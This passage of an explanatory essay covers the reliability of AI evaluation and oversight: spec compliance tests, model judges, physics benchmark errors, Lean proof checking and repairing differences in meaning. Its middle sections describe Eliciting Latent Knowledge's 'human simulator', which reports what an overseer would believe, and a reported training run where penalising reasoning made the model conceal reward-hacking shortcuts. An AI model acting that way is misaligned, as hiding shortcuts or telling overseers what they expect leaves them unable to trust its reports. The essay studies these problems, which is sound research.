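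The consensus could be wrong about a pupil's thinking, because the researchers had only transcripts, without the pupil's written work or the shared screen. A tutor could get better evidence by setting a similar problem, since a slip would probably not recur and a mistaken idea probably would. The researchers have more authority over when to withhold a diagnosis, because that depends partly on how much evidence their definitions require. *Agreement Is Not Validity* therefore advises against treating either human or model labels as the truth when trained experts often disagree.

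### Disagreements about a written policy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether the 2025 version was clear enough to apply. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict, such as doing as the user asks and giving honest business advice, and collected answers from OpenAI's models. Three evaluator models then read the whole Spec and judged whether each answer complied.

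Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, with an average of 72%. Given how often they found problems, chance alone would produce agreement on about 52%. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for three or more judges, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the Spec rather than to carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 approved because nothing in the curriculum was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. The evaluators didn't simply differ in strictness, because o3 was the stricter one about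 an answer explaining how banks assess loans. It objected that the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. The score of 0.42 measures agreement only between models, and people might not agree about these cases any better.

Sometimes no answer seemed to satisfy the Spec. For 1.1% of a random sample of requests, a majority of evaluators found fault with all five OpenAI models' answers. The figure was 5.1% for requests on which those models had differed widely. One cause was a conflict between rules. The Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous information, and a researcher's request could make it impossible to do both. In such a case there may be no fact about which answer complies until OpenAI decides which rule takes priority, just as there is no fact about whether a state's limit is 126 or 100 until the state decides.

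In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. According to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The 2025 results predate these changes, so they don't measure how clear the current version is. Broader principles could leave evaluators more room to disagree, though newer models may interpret them better.

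Judges can also agree about the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule in OpenAI's Spec that told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. Model judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges favored the rule's wording over its purpose, and that the rule was badly worded. OpenAI can change what the rule requires, but that would not change whether CPR helps someone whose heart has stopped.

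Ahmed and colleagues' main test checks whether a developer's model follows the developer's rules, with that same model as the judge. Anthropic's model passed about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. However, a model that misunderstands a rule may misunderstand it in the same way when it answers and when it grades, and so pass. This limitation also applies to other systems in which models grade models. Ahmed and colleagues got similar scores when they averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which suggests that the models weren't simply favouring themselves, but all three judges could still share a misreading.

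### What the model knows and what the overseer would believe

An overseer's verdict is least reliable when she can't see what matters. A model may have the missing information, but it is difficult to train the model to report it if humans decide which reports count as correct. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show by keeping track of what happens inside the vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal states might then encode that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen would think it was safe. The developers want a *reporter*, a component that reads those internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond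 still there?" They train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A *direct translator* finds the internal state that tracks the diamond and reports it. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the screen and reports that. Both give the same answer when the person's beliefs would be correct, but they differ when someone has faked the camera image, which is when the developers need the direct translator.

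Mistakes in the training examples make the problem worse. Suppose the developers label 1,000 cases, and a thief has fooled them in five. The direct translator matches their labels in 995 cases and the human simulator in all 1,000, so training for the best score favours the simulator.

The same could happen with the river reports. If model A has read a technician's note that the labels on bottles 1 and 3 were swapped, a direct translator would answer that sample 1 is clean, while a human simulator would repeat the inspector's mistaken belief that it is contaminated. The simulator would also agree with her about every other sample, whether she was right or wrong, so their two answers would count as only one independent judgment.

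Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator and looked for a case in which each would fail. For example, developers could penalise complicated reporters, since a simulation of a person might be complicated. But if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be more complicated still. Developers could also check whether a reporter's answers to related questions are consistent, but a good simulation of a consistent person would pass. These counterexamples show that the methods are not guaranteed to work, but they leave open how often training would produce a simulator. The problem also assumes that some internal state corresponds to the diamond, and the pointers problem gives reasons to question this.

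Google observed a related effect in training. Models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from the company's released models, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

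In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google could tell otherwise because it also examined the solutions. The result shows how training on what overseers see can make a model's account of its work look better while making it less accurate. It doesn't show that the model had become a human simulator.

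### When the reference answer is wrong

Tests of AI models usually compare the models' answers with reference answers written by people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 research calculations from physicists, with unpublished answers. An expert could do most of the calculations in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and programming tools, gave the correct final answer to 49.

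At first the researchers thought that Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's answer. The physicists' original judgments were evidence about the calculations, and more careful calculation showed that those judgments were wrong.

The researchers rechecked answers that differed from the reference, so this process mainly reveals mistakes that the two sides don't share. The same is true when one model checks another.

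Some apparent errors were differences in convention. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, so Chandra and colleagues accepted answers under each convention the models had chosen. The physicists' solutions didn't need correcting, because the answers didn't conflict once the conventions were clear.

The models could also agree on a wrong answer. One problem concerned a black string, a relative of the black hole that extends along an extra dimension. Without web access, three models from Google, DeepSeek and Z.ai all calculated the lengths of shortest paths, but the problem called for the smallest areas. A single physicist's answer would have been more accurate than a majority vote among the three. Astra was stronger than all of them, but it also made mistakes without web access and wrongly rejected two problems as impossible.

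Errors in reference answers are common enough to distort comparisons between models and people. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test that experts wrote for advanced models. The audit attributed 86 cases to errors in the test and eight to errors by the models. A physicist who answered every sound question correctly but never matched a faulty reference answer would have scored 57%. Experts also found errors in 30 of another 50 questions, on the physics of solids and liquids. They could repair 29 of the 30 by correcting the question or its answer, so the errors rarely required abandoning the comparison.

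### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer check can sometimes replace the reference answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Those communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks.

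No mathematician had to approve the individual steps. The proof would still have been valid if every expert had found one of the steps implausible. People chose Lean's rules and axioms, but they can't decide what follows from them.

People still have to confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one they wanted to prove. The difference can be easy to miss. In Lean, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction among them stops at zero, so 20 − 300 = 0. Suppose someone wants to state that the bacteria count didn't change between Monday and Tuesday, and writes

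Tuesday's count − Monday's count = 0.

If the count fell from 300 to 20, this formal statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the count did change. The proof contains no mistake, but the person who wrote the statement used a symbol that means something slightly different in Lean.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people have to interpret only the statement, which is much shorter than a proof would be. The zeta function ζ takes a complex number *s* and gives another. The hypothesis states that whenever ζ(*s*) = 0, either *s* is one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, or the real part of *s* is 1/2. Lean's main mathematical library states this in only a few lines. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there and excludes *s* = 1 from its version of the hypothesis.

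To know whether this is Riemann's hypothesis, a reader has to check those lines and the definitions they use, especially that of ζ. Two reviewers could both misread a definition and approve the wrong statement. But they have far less to check than if they had to follow the argument, and many other theorems in the library use the same definitions, so a mistake in one would probably cause trouble there too. Mathematicians' shared use of "zeta function" determines which function the definition has to match, much as a community's practice sets the standard for "contaminated".

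### Finding and repairing differences in meaning

Few tasks have a formal statement that people can check. When the inspector asks model A for a "clear" letter about the river, she may want short sentences, while the model supplies exact figures. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) call such a difference *conceptual misalignment* and propose a way to repair it. Their example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The user imagines bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable interpretation of the request.

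They describe each interpretation as a *frame*, which includes the features that matter for the task, their preferred values, how they depend on each other, and which have priority. For the poster, the AI's frame might contain colour and imagery but leave out the amount of text. If the person only says "make it less childish", the AI may change the colours, which were fine, and keep all the text.

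An "alignment game" is an exchange in which the two sides find such a difference, change something and check the result. Subramonyam and colleagues sort the possible moves by what they change:

- **The situation.** The person adds information, such as that children will see the poster from across a school hallway.
- **The reasoning.** The person suggests another way to think about the task, such as treating the poster like a museum display rather than a birthday invitation.
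- **The frame itself.** The person adds a missing feature or changes a priority, for example by putting readability above novelty.

The exchange can stop when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. Subramonyam and colleagues call this *task-sufficient* alignment. The inspector and model A can have very different associations with "contaminated" as long as they make the same decisions about the beach. A small difference in the limit can matter more, since a limit of 100 instead of 126 would close the beach on a day when the count was 110.

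The framework draws on theories of human cognition, earlier studies of interfaces and more than 200 hours of discussion between two of its creators. Its creators illustrate it with examples from writing, programming and teaching materials. The examples make the moves easy to understand, but they don't show whether people who use the moves reach a shared interpretation more often or faster than people who only revise their prompts.

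The tutoring study provides mixed evidence. Its researchers revised their definitions over about ten rounds, partly by examining cases where models and people disagreed, and tested each revision on new cases. The two people still disagreed about 29 of the final 100 excerpts, and the models still diagnosed too many conceptual gaps by the researchers' standard. The study doesn't report how much worse agreement would have been without the revisions. The two people resolved all 29 disagreements through discussion in about 90 minutes. But people can agree because one gives way, not only because they understand each other, so a better test would be whether they later label new excerpts alike without discussion.

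Another method, which Chalmers proposes in *Verbal Disputes*, is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. If the inspector calls sample 2 contaminated and model A calls it clean, they can replace both words with a count and a limit. They may find that both accept a count of 110 and differ only over the limit. If the model instead gives the count as 90, they disagree about the water and need another measurement. The method works well for "contaminated" because counts and limits are easier to agree on. Replacements for "polite", such as "respectful", may be just as disputed.

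Both methods rely on the model's reports about its own interpretation. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that a displayed frame may not faithfully represent the model's internal state. A model could learn to display whatever frame users approve of, just as a reporter could learn to predict what its overseer believes. The inspector can check a displayed frame, like a definition the model quotes, against the model's verdicts on new cases, as long as she withholds her own verdicts until it has answered.
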